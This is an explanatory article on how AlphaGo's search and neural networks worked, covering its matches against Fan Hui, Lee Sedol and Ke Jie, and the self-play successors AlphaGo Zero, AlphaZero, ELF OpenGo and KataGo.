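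When its search time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits. If a different move has the highest Q, it first searches for longer. It keeps the part of the tree below the move it played and continues searching while the opponent thinks. It resigns when its best move has a Q below −0.8, which means less than a 10% chance of winning.

### Which moves the search examines

The selection rule is a variant of PUCT, an algorithm that Christopher Rosin published in 2011. Like UCT, it adds a bonus to each move's average result, but it multiplies the bonus by P. Here are the three moves from the earlier UCT example, again with 100 total visits, results given as win rates from 0 to 1, and c = 1. The example ignores the other legal moves, which share the remaining probability.

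| Move | Visits | Win rate | P | Bonus | AlphaGo's score | UCT score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| B | 30 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| C | 10 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.41 | 1.08 |

UCT tries C next, but AlphaGo's rule selects A because the policy network gives C a very low probability of being a strong player's choice.

This lets AlphaGo concentrate on a few moves out of perhaps 250 and search them much more deeply. Crazy Stone did something similar by adding moves to the tree one at a time. AlphaGo includes all legal moves from the start, but most have such a small P that they receive few or no visits. Silver and colleagues also left out RAVE, which shares statistics between positions, because it did not seem to help once the policy network provided starting estimates.

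A good move with a tiny P may receive hardly any visits. If the win rates in the table stayed the same, AlphaGo's rule with c = 1 would not return to C until the position had about 50,000 visits. It does return eventually, because the bonus of a neglected move grows with √N, whereas in UCT it grows only with √(ln N). *Variance-Aware Prior-Based Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2025) describes this change as a heuristic, since it does not follow from the mathematics behind UCT.

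AlphaGo used c = 5 in its match against Fan Hui. Plaat concludes that it explored a lot, because most earlier programs used values below 0.75, but the two constants belong to different formulas. AlphaGo multiplies c by P, which is close to zero for most moves. It also scores results from −1 to +1, so c = 5 is equivalent to 2.5 on the table's scale. With that value, the search would return to C after about 9,000 visits.

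AlphaGo can run that many simulations from the root. At about 1,000 playouts per second on each of 40 threads, it would run about 200,000 in five seconds. But a position several moves deeper may get only a few hundred of them. If the opponent's best reply there has a P of 0.01, the search may barely explore it and so overrate the moves leading up to it. This probably contributed to AlphaGo's loss of a game to Lee Sedol in 2016, after his move 78.

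The search can still explore a move with a low P. According to Dean, the policy network gave a probability of about 1 in 10,000 that a human would play AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game of that match. With c = 5, an unvisited move with this probability has a bonus of only 0.1 after 40,000 visits to the position, so the search can find such a move near the root but probably not deep in the tree.

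### Why the weaker network guided the search

The search took P, the prior probability of each move, from the supervised network, although the reinforcement-learning network was the stronger player. Silver and colleagues attributed this to the greater variety of moves that the supervised network had learned from human players.

The two training methods would likely produce this difference. Suppose strong players choose move A in 60% of similar positions and move B in 40%. A network trained to predict their moves does best by assigning the same probabilities. Now suppose a network wins 51% of its own games after playing A and 49% after playing B. Reinforcement learning keeps shifting probability towards A, and with enough training the network almost never plays B. This is fine when the network plays without search, but in a search B gets almost no visits, even if A has a tactical flaw that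 the network missed.

Soemers, Piette and colleagues tested a related idea in several board games in *Learning Policies from Self-Play with Policy Gradients and MCTS Value Estimates* (2019). They trained some policies to imitate how a tree search distributed its visits, and others to choose the moves with the best results. The second group played at least as well but concentrated their probability on fewer moves. This fits the explanation but is indirect evidence, because these policies were much simpler than AlphaGo's networks and none imitated people. Plaat is still surprised that the weaker network guided the search better, and thinks the reasons need more research.

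Reinforcement learning did improve AlphaGo's evaluations of positions. When Silver and colleagues tried a value network that instead predicted the results of the supervised network's games, AlphaGo played worse. Evaluating a position accurately depends on strong play from that point on, whereas a search needs a list of moves that includes the right one.

### Parallel search and hardware

A network evaluation takes longer than a whole playout, so the CPUs would be idle most of the time if every simulation waited for the networks. AlphaGo therefore runs the tree search and playouts on CPUs and the networks on GPUs, without making either wait for the other. A new position in the tree first gets rough values of P from a simple pattern-based policy, similar to the one for playouts but with more features. The policy network's values replace them as soon as they are ready. If the GPUs fall behind,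 AlphaGo raises the number of visits a position needs before it joins the tree.

The program also saves time by evaluating each position in only one of the board's eight orientations, which it picks at random. Across many positions, errors that depend on the orientation tend to average out.

Another problem is that simultaneous threads would all follow the same path, since they use the same statistics. AlphaGo discourages this with a "virtual loss". When a thread selects a move, the program records three lost playouts for it, then removes them once the real result arrives. Suppose that in the example above, the win rates come only from playouts and several threads start at the root at once. The first three choose A, so its record changes from 36 wins in 60 visits to 36 in 69. Its score falls to just below 0.60, while B's rises to just above 0.60, so the fourth thread explores B.

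The single-machine version of AlphaGo used 40 search threads, 48 CPUs and 8 GPUs. The distributed version, which played Fan Hui, used 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs. One master machine held the whole tree and sent leaves to the other machines for playouts and network evaluations. In MoGo's earlier cluster version, each machine instead grew the deeper parts of the tree separately.

Silver and colleagues measured how AlphaGo's strength depended on its hardware, with two seconds per move.

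| Version | Search threads | CPUs | GPUs | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single machine | 1 | 48 | 8 | 2,203 |
| Single machine | 40 | 48 | 1 | 2,181 |
| Single machine | 40 | 48 | 2 | 2,738 |
| Single machine | 40 | 48 | 8 | 2,890 |
| Distributed | 12 | 428 | 64 | 2,937 |
| Distributed | 40 | 1,202 | 176 | 3,140 |
| Distributed | 64 | 1,920 | 280 | 3,168 |

Adding a second GPU raised AlphaGo's rating by 557 Elo points, but the next six together added only 152. AlphaGo with 40 threads and one GPU was no stronger than with one thread and eight GPUs, presumably because positions queued up for the networks. Going from 8 GPUs to 176 added 250 points. The largest version won 53% of its games against the one with 176 GPUs, too small a lead to distinguish from chance.

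Even the distributed version searched far less than Deep Blue had. According to Silver and colleagues, Deep Blue examined thousands of times as many positions when it played Garry Kasparov at chess as AlphaGo did against Fan Hui.

### The tournament against other programs

Silver and colleagues ran a tournament between AlphaGo and five other programs, allowing at most five seconds per move and using Chinese rules with a komi of 7.5. Single-machine AlphaGo won 494 of 495 even games. Its one loss seems to have been to Zen. AlphaGo also gave the three strongest opponents four handicap stones.

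| Opponent | CPUs | Elo rating | AlphaGo's wins in even games | AlphaGo's wins giving four stones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | 32 | 1,929 | 100% | 77% |
| Zen | 8 | 1,888 | 99% | 86% |
| Pachi | 16 | 1,298 | 100% | 99% |
| Fuego | 16 | 1,148 | 100% | – |
| GNU Go | 1 | 431 | 100% | – |

On this scale, single-machine AlphaGo had a rating of 2,890 and the distributed version 3,140. The distributed version won 77% of its games against the single-machine version and all its games against other programs. Silver and colleagues tied the scale to human ratings by fixing Fan Hui's rating at 2,908.

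The single-machine version was rated 961 points above Crazy Stone, or about four amateur dan ranks at 230 points each. A gap that large implies a win rate of 99.6%, so games without a handicap are a poorer measure of its exact size than handicap games. Four stones raised Crazy Stone's rating by about 600 points, and AlphaGo still won more than three quarters of the games. Two years earlier, Crazy Stone had needed four stones to beat the professional Norimoto Yoda.

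The four-stone handicap AlphaGo gave was slightly smaller than usual, though. Komi is normally close to zero in a handicap game, but AlphaGo, playing White, kept the full 7.5 points because its value network had learned only from games with that komi. Silver and colleagues calculated that this made the four stones worth three free moves instead of three and a half.

The programs ran on unequal hardware. Each used the best configuration it supported, and AlphaGo's eight GPUs gave it a lot of computing power that the others could not use. But this does not explain most of the gap. With only one GPU and two seconds per move, AlphaGo was still rated 2,181, about 250 points above Crazy Stone with five seconds per move.

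### Removing parts of the program

To find out what made AlphaGo stronger, Silver and colleagues tested versions without some of its parts, again with five seconds per move. The versions that searched without the policy network took P from the simple pattern-based policy that normally supplies the temporary values.

| Parts in use | Elo rating | Wins against Crazy Stone |
|---|---|---|
| Policy network, value network and playouts | 2,890 | 100% |
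| Policy network and playouts | 2,416 | 98% |
| Policy network and value network | 2,177 | 74% |
| Value network and playouts | 2,077 | 80% |
| Value network only | 1,655 | 36% |
| Playouts only | 1,457 | 5% |
| Policy network without search | 1,517 | 8% |

The version of AlphaGo that used only playouts is close to an older Monte Carlo program with learned patterns. It beat Pachi in 78% of games but was much weaker than Crazy Stone and Zen, so AlphaGo's advantage over those two programs did not come from a better basic search or better playouts.

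Adding the policy network to this version raised its rating by 959 points, enough to beat Crazy Stone almost every time. Adding the value network instead gave a smaller gain of 620 points, which was still enough to overtake Crazy Stone. With both networks, the gain was 1,433 points. AlphaGo didn't need the value network to beat the older programs, but without it the single-machine version would have been rated almost 500 points below Fan Hui instead of level with him.

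Removing the playouts from the full program lowered its rating by 713 points, while removing the value network lowered it by 474. This is surprising, because the value network had been more accurate than the average of 100 fast playouts from the same position. One possible reason is that a search runs many more than 100 playouts and starts them from positions it has reached by good moves. The version without the value network could also run the policy network on all eight GPUs, whereas the version without playouts used two for the policy network and six for the value network. The version without the value network won 61% of its games against the version without playouts, less than the 80% that their ratings imply.

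*Neural Networks for Chess* calls it odd that neither the value network nor playouts alone came close to the strength of the two together. The full program won 95% of its games against the version without the value network and 99% against the version without playouts. Silver and colleagues explain this by the different strengths of the two methods. The value network approximates the outcome of games between strong players, while a playout gives the exact score of a game between weaker ones. If the errors of two estimates are independent and of similar size, averaging them gives an error about 30% smaller than that of either one. The search can also correct a mistake sooner if one of the two evaluations reveals it.

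The policy network's speed mattered as well as its accuracy. A smaller network with 128 filters per layer instead of 192 won only 36% of games against the match network when both played without search. Inside AlphaGo, the smaller network won 53%, because it took 2.8 milliseconds per position instead of 4.8. Search did not make up for a network with too little information. The network that received only the stones and a constant won 25% of games without search and 15% inside AlphaGo.

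Without any search, the policy network was 1,373 Elo points weaker than the full program. It won all of its handful of games against Zen but only 8% of its games against Crazy Stone, which is hard to reconcile with the two programs' similar ratings. Search remained important even after the networks improved. According to *Multiple Policy Value Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2019), search added about 2,000 Elo points to the network of AlphaGo Zero, AlphaGo's self-taught successor.

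## AlphaGo's matches with professionals and the game it lost

AlphaGo could beat other programs and still share their blind spots. Chris Maddison, one of its researchers, told the University of Toronto that it was hard to know whether tests against other programs were accurate until AlphaGo played a human. DeepMind arranged three matches with professionals between October 2015 and May 2017. AlphaGo won all three and lost one formal game, the fourth game against Lee Sedol.

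### Ten games against Fan Hui

Fan Hui, a 2 dan professional, had been European champion three years in a row when he played AlphaGo in London from 5 to 9 October 2015. The referee, Toby Manning, describes the games in the British Go Journal's *Special Computer Go insert covering the AlphaGo v Fan Hui match* (2016). In the formal games, played in the mornings, each player had an hour plus three 30-second overtime periods. A player used up a period only by spending more than 30 seconds on a move. The informal afternoon games had no main time, only the overtime periods.

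| Games | AlphaGo's wins | Fan's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Formal | 5 | 0 |
| Informal | 3 | 2 |

AlphaGo won the first formal game by 2.5 points, according to Silver and colleagues (the journal gives 1.5), and Fan resigned the other four. He thought longer time limits would help him, but both his wins came in the fast games. With so few games, that may be chance. AlphaGo's eight wins in ten are consistent with its rating, which was 232 Elo points above Fan's, a gap that implies a 79% win rate. However, Silver and colleagues used games against Fan to calculate the ratings, so the agreement is not independent evidence that they are accurate.

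Manning saw several errors by AlphaGo. In the second formal game, its opening mistake would have let Fan capture six stones. In the third, it gave up a very large corner for too little, then played a stone into another corner where it could not live, which only helped Fan. Fan threw this game away by overreaching and then failing to secure a group. Jon Diamond, the president of the British Go Association, noticed that AlphaGo sometimes made unnecessary forcing moves, as earlier Monte Carlo programs had. Otherwise he could not tell from the game records which player was the program.

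Hajin Lee, a Korean professional, thought AlphaGo was stronger than Fan but doubted it could beat the best players. Lee Sedol, its next opponent, expected to win 5–0 or perhaps 4–1, according to NPR's *After three losses, master Go player scores a win against computer* (2016).

### Looking for weaknesses before Seoul

Fan then became an adviser to DeepMind and played practice games against AlphaGo to look for weaknesses. The programmers told NPR that they did not play well enough to find these themselves. Fan improved too, and by March 2016 his world ranking had reportedly risen from 633 to around 300.

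Meanwhile, DeepMind improved the search and both networks, and replaced the GPUs with tensor processing units (TPUs), chips that Google had designed for neural networks. The new version won more than half its games against the October version even when it gave three or four handicap stones. DeepMind warned that the new version's rating came from games between versions of AlphaGo. MoGo's developers had missed their program's weakness in killing shapes because they tested it in much the same way.

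The team already knew about one serious problem. David Silver, who led the project, later said that in about one game in five AlphaGo developed what the team called a delusion, misjudging part of the position for tens of moves. Without a delusion, it seemed to play far better than any human. If each game had a 20% chance of a delusion, a five-game match had a 67% chance (1 − 0.8^5) of including at least one. Just before the match, the team members held up fingers to show how many games they thought AlphaGo would win, and Silver held up four.

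### The first three games against Lee Sedol

Lee, a 9 dan professional from South Korea, had won 18 international titles. The match took place in Seoul under Chinese rules with a komi of 7.5. Each player had two hours per game and three 60-second overtime periods. All five games ended in resignation.

| Game | Date in March 2016 | Black | Winner | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | Lee | AlphaGo | 186 |
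| 2 | 10 | AlphaGo | AlphaGo | 211 |
| 3 | 12 | Lee | AlphaGo | 176 |
| 4 | 13 | AlphaGo | Lee | 180 |
| 5 | 15 | Lee | AlphaGo | 280 |

In the first game, Lee tested AlphaGo with a strange seventh move, which it answered well. At move 102, AlphaGo invaded an area on the right that Lee had expected to keep, and he thought for more than ten minutes about his reply. Some observers believed Lee was in control until the last twenty minutes, but David Ormerod, who analysed the match for the website Go Game Guru, thought AlphaGo had done better in the opening.

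Opinions also differed on the second game. Lee said he had never felt ahead, according to the American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo Scores Another Win to Go Up 2-0 Against Lee Sedol* (2016), but the professional An Younggil thought the lead changed hands several times. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said the program's estimate had clearly favoured AlphaGo from about the middle of the game. Commentators thought AlphaGo's move 167 was a blunder, but it may just have given up points to make the win safer.

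In the third game, AlphaGo invaded Lee's area of influence at move 12 and had to defend a weak group there. Lee attacked the group but didn't gain enough. From move 131 he started a complicated fight that led to a double ko, two kos at the same time. According to Silver, no earlier program had handled a double ko correctly. AlphaGo did, and at move 148 it even left the fight to play elsewhere. Lee resigned at move 176, which decided the match.

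### Move 37

The most famous move of the second game was AlphaGo's move 37, a shoulder hit: a stone placed diagonally next to an enemy stone, on the side facing the centre, to press it towards the edge. Players normally use it against stones on the third line from the edge, but Lee's stone was on the fourth line and AlphaGo's on the fifth, so Lee could take more territory underneath. Ioannis Antonoglou, an engineer on the AlphaGo team, recalls in Sequoia Capital's *ReflectionAI founder Ioannis Antonoglou* that the team at first thought the program had made an error.

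The policy network's probability of about 1 in 10,000 for this move estimated how often a strong human player would choose it, not how likely it was to win. There were about 325 legal moves, so this probability was roughly 30 times lower than the chance of picking the move at random.

AlphaGo could still choose it because this probability affects only the bonus in the selection rule, not the move's average value. For example, using invented values and the settings of October 2015, suppose an ordinary move has a probability of 0.3, an average value of 0.10 and half of all visits, and an unvisited move starts with a value of 0.

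1. After 53,000 visits to the position, the ordinary move has a score of 0.113. The bonus of the neglected move has grown to 0.115, so the search tries it.
2. The first positions behind the neglected move turn out well, and its average value is 0.14.
3. This is higher than the ordinary move's score, so the search keeps returning to the new move until it has the most visits.

At the single-machine version's speed, the first step takes little more than a second. Most moves with such a low probability do badly when the search tries them, and their bonus then shrinks to almost nothing.

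Move 37 was a good example of a program going beyond the human games it had learned from, because the value network had learned from self-play. It is less certain that the move won the game, since An thought Lee's answer was excellent and saw the lead change afterwards. Hassabis singles out only this move as a sign of AI's potential in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026), which he wrote for the match's tenth anniversary. Lee appeared with him in Seoul that April. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sedol* (2026), Lee said he had taken pride in playing creatively, but AlphaGo made him realise how limited his perspective was.

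### Game four

The first eleven moves of the fourth game were the same as in the second. Lee, playing White, took territory along the edges and in the corners and let AlphaGo build up influence at the top and in the centre. At move 40 he began to invade. Michael Redmond, a 9 dan professional who commented on the match, told Chris Garlock of the American Go E-Journal that Lee had been trying this strategy, called amashi, without success since the second game. AlphaGo gave up four stones to take the initiative, and by move 76 commentators had started to think Lee's position was lost.

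Lee's move 78 was a wedge, a stone placed between two black stones one point apart in the centre. It threatened to separate them and break up the area Black had been building. AlphaGo replied from the left-hand side, at K10. Google's report on the match, *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge*, notes that commentators praised move 78 and called AlphaGo's reply a mistake. The program's estimates did not show the mistake until much later.

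| Move | What happened |
|---|---|
| 78 | Lee plays the wedge |
| 79 | AlphaGo replies wrongly; its value network gives it about a 70% chance of winning |
| 82 | Lee plays a strong follow-up |
| 87 | AlphaGo's estimate falls sharply |
| 87–101 | AlphaGo plays a series of very bad moves |
| 92 | Lee has taken the lead |
| 180 | AlphaGo resigns |

The estimates come from Hassabis, as quoted by NPR. The estimate fell eight moves after the mistake, with each player making four of them. In Barcelona, the experimental Fuego's estimate had taken eleven moves to fall after a similar mistake.

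Part of the explanation is that AlphaGo barely searched the wedge before Lee played it. In the online discussion *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* (2016), a British 4 dan amateur reported that Hassabis had said in an interview that the program gave the move a probability of less than 1 in 10,000. Move 37 had about the same probability, but the search probably treated the two moves differently once it had tried them. Move 37 looked good early on, so the search visited it more. According to Antonoglou, AlphaGo evaluated the wedge as a mistake by Lee. A move with a tiny probability and a bad first result gets almost no further visits, so the search would not have found the follow-up moves that made the wedge dangerous.

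Ormerod suspected that the program had pruned the line of play containing the wedge. AlphaGo did not prune moves, but visiting a move only a few times during the search has nearly the same effect.

The wedge's low probability explains why AlphaGo did not prepare for it, but it is a weaker explanation for the wrong reply. Once the stone was on the board, AlphaGo could spend its whole search on the resulting position, yet it must still have misjudged what would happen next. This is likely because White's best continuations also had low probabilities, so the search barely explored them. The value network may also have been wrong, since its training games would rarely have contained a fight like this one.

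Ormerod pointed out that after the estimate fell, AlphaGo played moves typical of Monte Carlo programs that are far behind. At move 97, for example, it put a stone between two white stones in the bottom left corner, which could work only if Lee blundered. Lee answered right next to it. According to An, AlphaGo could still have fought on until move 105, which he called the final losing move. It later played some good tactics but could not catch up. It resigned when its estimate dropped below 20%, while the October version had used a limit of 10%.

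### Whether move 78 worked

Gu Li, a 9 dan professional who commented on the match in China, called move 78 "divine" and said he had not foreseen it. But in an online discussion on the day of the game, the British amateur wrote that Kim Myungwan, another 9 dan professional, and Hajin Lee had been unable to make the move work if Black answered correctly.

The argument was mostly about a black reply at L10, directly below the wedge. One participant in *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* maintained that L10 was stronger than AlphaGo's move. Another had heard that Gu and Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, had found variations that favoured Lee, but their video commentaries, which someone linked, did not cover L10 and so did not refute the objection.

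A later computer review of the game supports Kim's view. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020) found that KataGo would have kept a comfortable lead after move 78. KataGo has serious weaknesses, but its analysis here matches that of professionals who studied the position without it. When Lee retired in 2019, he attributed his win to a bug in AlphaGo.

The wedge therefore probably failed against correct play, but it could still have been Lee's best choice. He was losing, and a quieter move would have left AlphaGo with an easy win. The wedge required an exact answer that strong professionals needed time to find.

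### Game five and the delusions

Lee had won with White, so he asked to play Black in the last game, and DeepMind agreed. Fan, Gu and Zhou's *Game 5*, DeepMind's commentary on it, reports AlphaGo's win estimate after move 26 as 56%. Between moves 48 and 58, AlphaGo started a fight in the bottom right corner and lost a group it could have saved. Hassabis called this a bad mistake. Redmond suspected that AlphaGo had overlooked a technique called the tombstone squeeze. People learn it as a pattern, but working it out from scratch takes a long sequence of moves.

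The team thought AlphaGo had another delusion, because its estimate hardly changed when the group died. By move 68 the estimate was above 70%, about what it had been after the mistake in game four. This time the program was right, because the dead stones made a later move in the corner work, and AlphaGo gained territory at the bottom and influence in the centre. Fan and colleagues think Lee's unexpected profit made him too cautious at move 79, when he made an eye for a threatened group instead of running into the centre. AlphaGo's estimate rose to 76% at move 80 and 92% at move 144. Silver said the team realised only in the last few moves that AlphaGo had been right throughout.

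An estimate that stayed high after the loss of a group could mean either a delusion or a correct judgement of the whole board. The programmers could not tell which during the game, and even Fan and colleagues needed AlphaGo's own data to argue that it had not misjudged the position. This made delusions hard to find by watching the program play itself. After game four, DeepMind said in a statement carried by beSUCCESS that it was "hard to find weaknesses from internal evaluations alone".

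After the match, the team assembled a set of tests to measure AlphaGo's blind spots and tried several ways to remove them. According to Antonoglou, the most effective was to train a larger network on more self-play games, with a new design in which one network produced both the move probabilities and the value. He says that these changes and the better algorithms of AlphaZero, a later program, eliminated the blind spots. Silver similarly says that if a program wrongly expects to win from a certain kind of position, further self-play will sometimes reach such positions, and the resulting losses will correct the estimate.

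This works only if a position occurs in self-play and the two sides do not misplay it in the same way. DeepMind could confirm by testing that the known delusions were gone, but it could not rule out undiscovered ones.

### AlphaGo Master and Ke Jie

The next version, AlphaGo Master, played on two Asian Go servers from 29 December 2016 to 4 January 2017. DeepMind did not at first reveal what it was. Master won all 60 of its games against leading professionals, including Ke Jie. If it had still been losing one game in five on average, its chance of winning 60 in a row would have been about 1 in 650,000. But a program that lost one game in twenty would do so about 5% of the time, so the record does not rule out occasional delusions. The games were also fast, so the professionals had little time to look for them.

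Ke had much more time in his official match against AlphaGo in Wuzhen, China, in May 2017. He lost the first game by half a point, the smallest possible margin, and resigned the other two. AlphaGo did not play to maximize its margin, so the half point does not mean that the first game was close.

DeepMind retired AlphaGo from competition after the match and published 50 games the program had played against itself. It kept the program private, so nobody outside the company could find its weaknesses by playing it repeatedly, as Jean-loup Gailly had done with HandTalk.

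## Learning from self-play alone: AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and KataGo

AlphaGo's networks learned first from human games, using 48 planes of input that programmers had designed. In October 2017, DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, which started with random moves and learned only by playing against itself. Silver and Hassabis (2017) describe three other simplifications in *AlphaGo Zero*. A single network produces both the move probabilities and the value. Its input contains only the stones in the current position and a few earlier ones, with no information about liberties or ladders. The search has no playouts, so the network alone evaluates each new position.

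AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat Lee Sedol, had been a step in this direction. Its value network learned from fast games that AlphaGo played against itself using search, rather than from games between policy networks, and DeepMind repeated this process several times.

### The training loop

A search usually finds better moves than the network that guides it, because it looks ahead. AlphaGo Zero's network learns to choose the moves the search would choose, but without searching, and the improved network then makes the next search stronger. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe this process as a loop whose parts run at the same time.

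1. The best network so far plays 25,000 games against itself. It runs 1,600 simulations before each move, which takes about 0.4 seconds.
2. For each position, the program stores the share of the visits that each move received, π. When the game ends, it adds the result for the player to move, z, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.
3. The program draws random positions from the latest 500,000 games and adjusts the network's weights, so that its move probabilities p move towards π and its value v moves towards z.
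4. After every 1,000 adjustments, the new network plays 400 games against the best one. If it wins more than 55%, it becomes the best network and generates the next games.

Each adjustment reduces a quantity called the loss:

l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

- (z − v)² is the squared error of the network's prediction of the winner.
- −π·log p is the cross-entropy. The program multiplies each move's π by the logarithm of its p, adds up the products and reverses the sign. The result is large if the network gives a low probability to a move that the search visited often.
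- c‖θ‖² is the sum of the squares of all the weights, θ, multiplied by a small constant, c = 0.0001. It discourages large weights, which reduces overfitting.

Suppose the network prefers move A, but the search finds a strong reply to A and spends most of its visits on B.

| Move | Network's probability, p | Share of visits, π | π − p |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.70 | +0.40 |
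| C | 0.20 | 0.05 | −0.15 |

The cross-entropy is 1.10, and it would fall to 0.75 if p matched π exactly. If the network gave the position a value of 0.2 and the player went on to win, the squared error adds 0.64. Training changes each move's score in proportion to the last column, so B becomes more probable. In similar positions later, the search examines B early and can use its visits on the moves that follow.

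AlphaGo's reinforcement learning made all of a player's moves in a game more probable if that player won and less probable if it lost. AlphaGo Zero's network learns from a separate target for each position, and the target usually includes several reasonable moves. It is therefore less likely to develop the narrow preferences that made AlphaGo's reinforcement-learning network a poor guide for the search.

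The loop could still get stuck if the network gave a good move such a low probability that the search never tried it. To prevent this, the program picks its first 30 moves of each game at random, in proportion to their visits. It also adds noise to the probabilities at the root of the search:

P = 0.75 · p + 0.25 · η

where η is a random set of probabilities that favours a few moves. Lee Sedol's wedge had a probability of less than 1 in 10,000. If η happened to give such a move 0.1, its P would rise to about 0.025, enough for the search to examine it. But the noise affects only the position on the board and not those deeper in the tree, where the search can still neglect an unusual reply.

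### Results against earlier versions

DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero from scratch twice. Its network consists of residual blocks, each of which adds the output of two convolutional layers to the block's input. A block can therefore leave its input almost unchanged when no change is useful, which makes a network with many layers easier to train.

| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Training time | 3 days | 40 days |
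| Residual blocks | 20 | 40 |
| Self-play games | 4.9 million | 29 million |
| Opponent | AlphaGo Lee | AlphaGo Master |
| Result | 100–0 | 89–11 |

In the first run, AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours. It won their match using one machine with 4 TPUs, while AlphaGo Lee used 48 TPUs. In a tournament with five seconds per move, the program from the second run was rated 5,185, compared with 4,858 for Master, 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee and 3,144 for the version that beat Fan Hui. The network alone, playing its most probable move without search, was rated 3,055.

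Master used playouts and the old hand-designed inputs as well as human games, so AlphaGo Zero's win against it does not show that learning from human games made it weaker. Silver and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by training a network of the same design to imitate human players on KGS. It predicted 60.4% of their moves, a record at the time, and was better than AlphaGo Zero's network at predicting professionals' moves and results. AlphaGo Zero nevertheless became the stronger player within 24 hours of training. Self-play was therefore better than imitation alone, but the experiment did not test imitation followed by self-play.

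The new network design accounted for much of the improvement. When Silver and colleagues trained different designs on the same set of games, residual blocks added more than 600 Elo points and combining the policy and value networks added about another 600. Combining the networks also saves computation, but Silver and colleagues thought the greater benefit was that the network has to learn features useful for predicting both moves and winners.

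### Ladders came late

After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero tried to capture everything, as human beginners do. After 19 hours it had learned the basics of life and death, and after 70 hours it played balanced games with several fights at once. It also discovered standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later chose new variations over some of them.

AlphaGo Zero learned ladders much later than most other tactics, although they are one of the first things human players learn. The Economist's *The latest AI can work things out without being taught* attributes this difference to people's ability to extrapolate. A ladder repeats a simple pattern, so a novice can follow it across the board in their head. AlphaGo Zero had to learn the results from examples.

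AlphaGo had avoided this problem by using a small search to work out ladders before passing the position to the network. AlphaGo Zero's network had to learn to follow the chase step by step, and a stone anywhere along the path can change the result. Distance does not fully explain the difficulty, since 20 residual blocks contain 40 convolutional layers and information can cross the board in 18 layers.

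### What AlphaZero changed

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, December 2017) applied AlphaGo Zero's method to chess, shogi and Go. The resulting program, AlphaZero, kept the same loss function but made the training more general.

- It updates a single network continuously. New versions generate games immediately, without first having to beat the previous best.
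- It does not use rotations and reflections of the board, because chess and shogi are not symmetrical.
- It predicts the expected result instead of the chance of winning, because chess games can end in a draw.
- It uses the same search settings for all three games, except that the amount of noise depends on the typical number of legal moves.

AlphaZero trained separately for each game, with 5,000 TPUs generating games and 64 training the network. It lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, a leading alpha-beta chess program, even though it searched about 80,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 70 million.

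In Go, AlphaZero passed AlphaGo Lee after eight hours of training. It then beat a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for only three days, 60 games to 40. That score implies a lead of about 70 Elo points, but with only 100 games the true difference could be close to zero. AlphaZero's main contribution to Go was therefore a simpler training method that could use a lot of hardware at once, rather than much stronger play.

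### Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo

DeepMind released neither program, so others rebuilt them from the papers. *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020) describes Leela Zero as an open-source program whose volunteers donate GPU time. Its training took years. Facebook used 2,000 GPUs to train ELF OpenGo, whose main run took 16 days and about 20 million games. Tian, Ma and colleagues published the code, the networks and the games in *ELF OpenGo* (2019).

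An early version of ELF OpenGo played five games each against four of the world's top 30 professionals and won all 20. It had up to 50 seconds per move on a single GPU, while the professionals had no time limit. One of them was Shin Jin-seo, then ranked fifth, who would play KataGo in 2026. The program's estimates sometimes dropped suddenly during these games, which revealed weaknesses such as misread ladders, but the professionals could not keep their advantage. The same version beat Leela Zero, then the strongest open program, in 980 of 998 games.

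Since Facebook had kept the networks from every stage of training, Tian and colleagues could study how the program learned. They tested the networks on 100 prepared ladder positions. The networks improved overall but sometimes got worse, and they still made mistakes late in training. Increasing the search from 1,600 to 6,400 simulations reduced the mistakes but didn't eliminate them. Tian and colleagues suspect that convolutional networks memorise particular ladders instead of learning a general rule.

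They also expected the program to learn the end of the game first and the opening last. At the start of training, the network's values are meaningless, so the search gets useful information only near the end of a game, where it can reach positions that the rules score. Knowledge should then spread to progressively earlier moves. The program did learn moves 1 to 60 more slowly, but it learned moves 61 to 120 about as fast as moves 121 to 180.

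The tests also showed that a program's self-play rating can hide weaknesses against other opponents. When each network is rated only on its games against the previous one, a network that wins those games gets a higher rating even if it has become worse against older networks. Facebook's ratings, calculated this way, rose steadily during a part of training when a comparison between all the networks showed a decline.

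### How KataGo learned with less computing power

David Wu developed KataGo under the name lightvector, and many volunteers later contributed. Like AlphaGo Zero, it starts from random play and uses no human games. Wu (2019) showed in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* that KataGo could overtake ELF OpenGo with about one fiftieth of the computation.

| Program | Hardware for self-play | Time | Total |
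|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 5,000 TPUs | several days | 41 TPU-years |
| ELF OpenGo | 2,000 GPUs | 13–14 days | 74 GPU-years |
| KataGo | about 27 GPUs | 19 days | 1.4 GPU-years |

These are Wu's estimates, and those for the other programs are rough. *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (Tsai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives 1.5 million TPU-hours for AlphaZero, about four times Wu's figure. KataGo won 239 of 400 games against ELF OpenGo when both ran 1,600 playouts per move, and 254 of 400 when both had 7.5 seconds.

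KataGo's largest saving came from additional training targets. In AlphaGo Zero, every position in a game has the same label, the winner. Suppose Black loses by three points because a corner group worth 20 points dies unexpectedly. The result alone doesn't show which part of the board the network misjudged. KataGo's network also predicts the final score and who will own each point on the board at the end of the game. Its ownership errors are concentrated in that corner, so training corrects them there.

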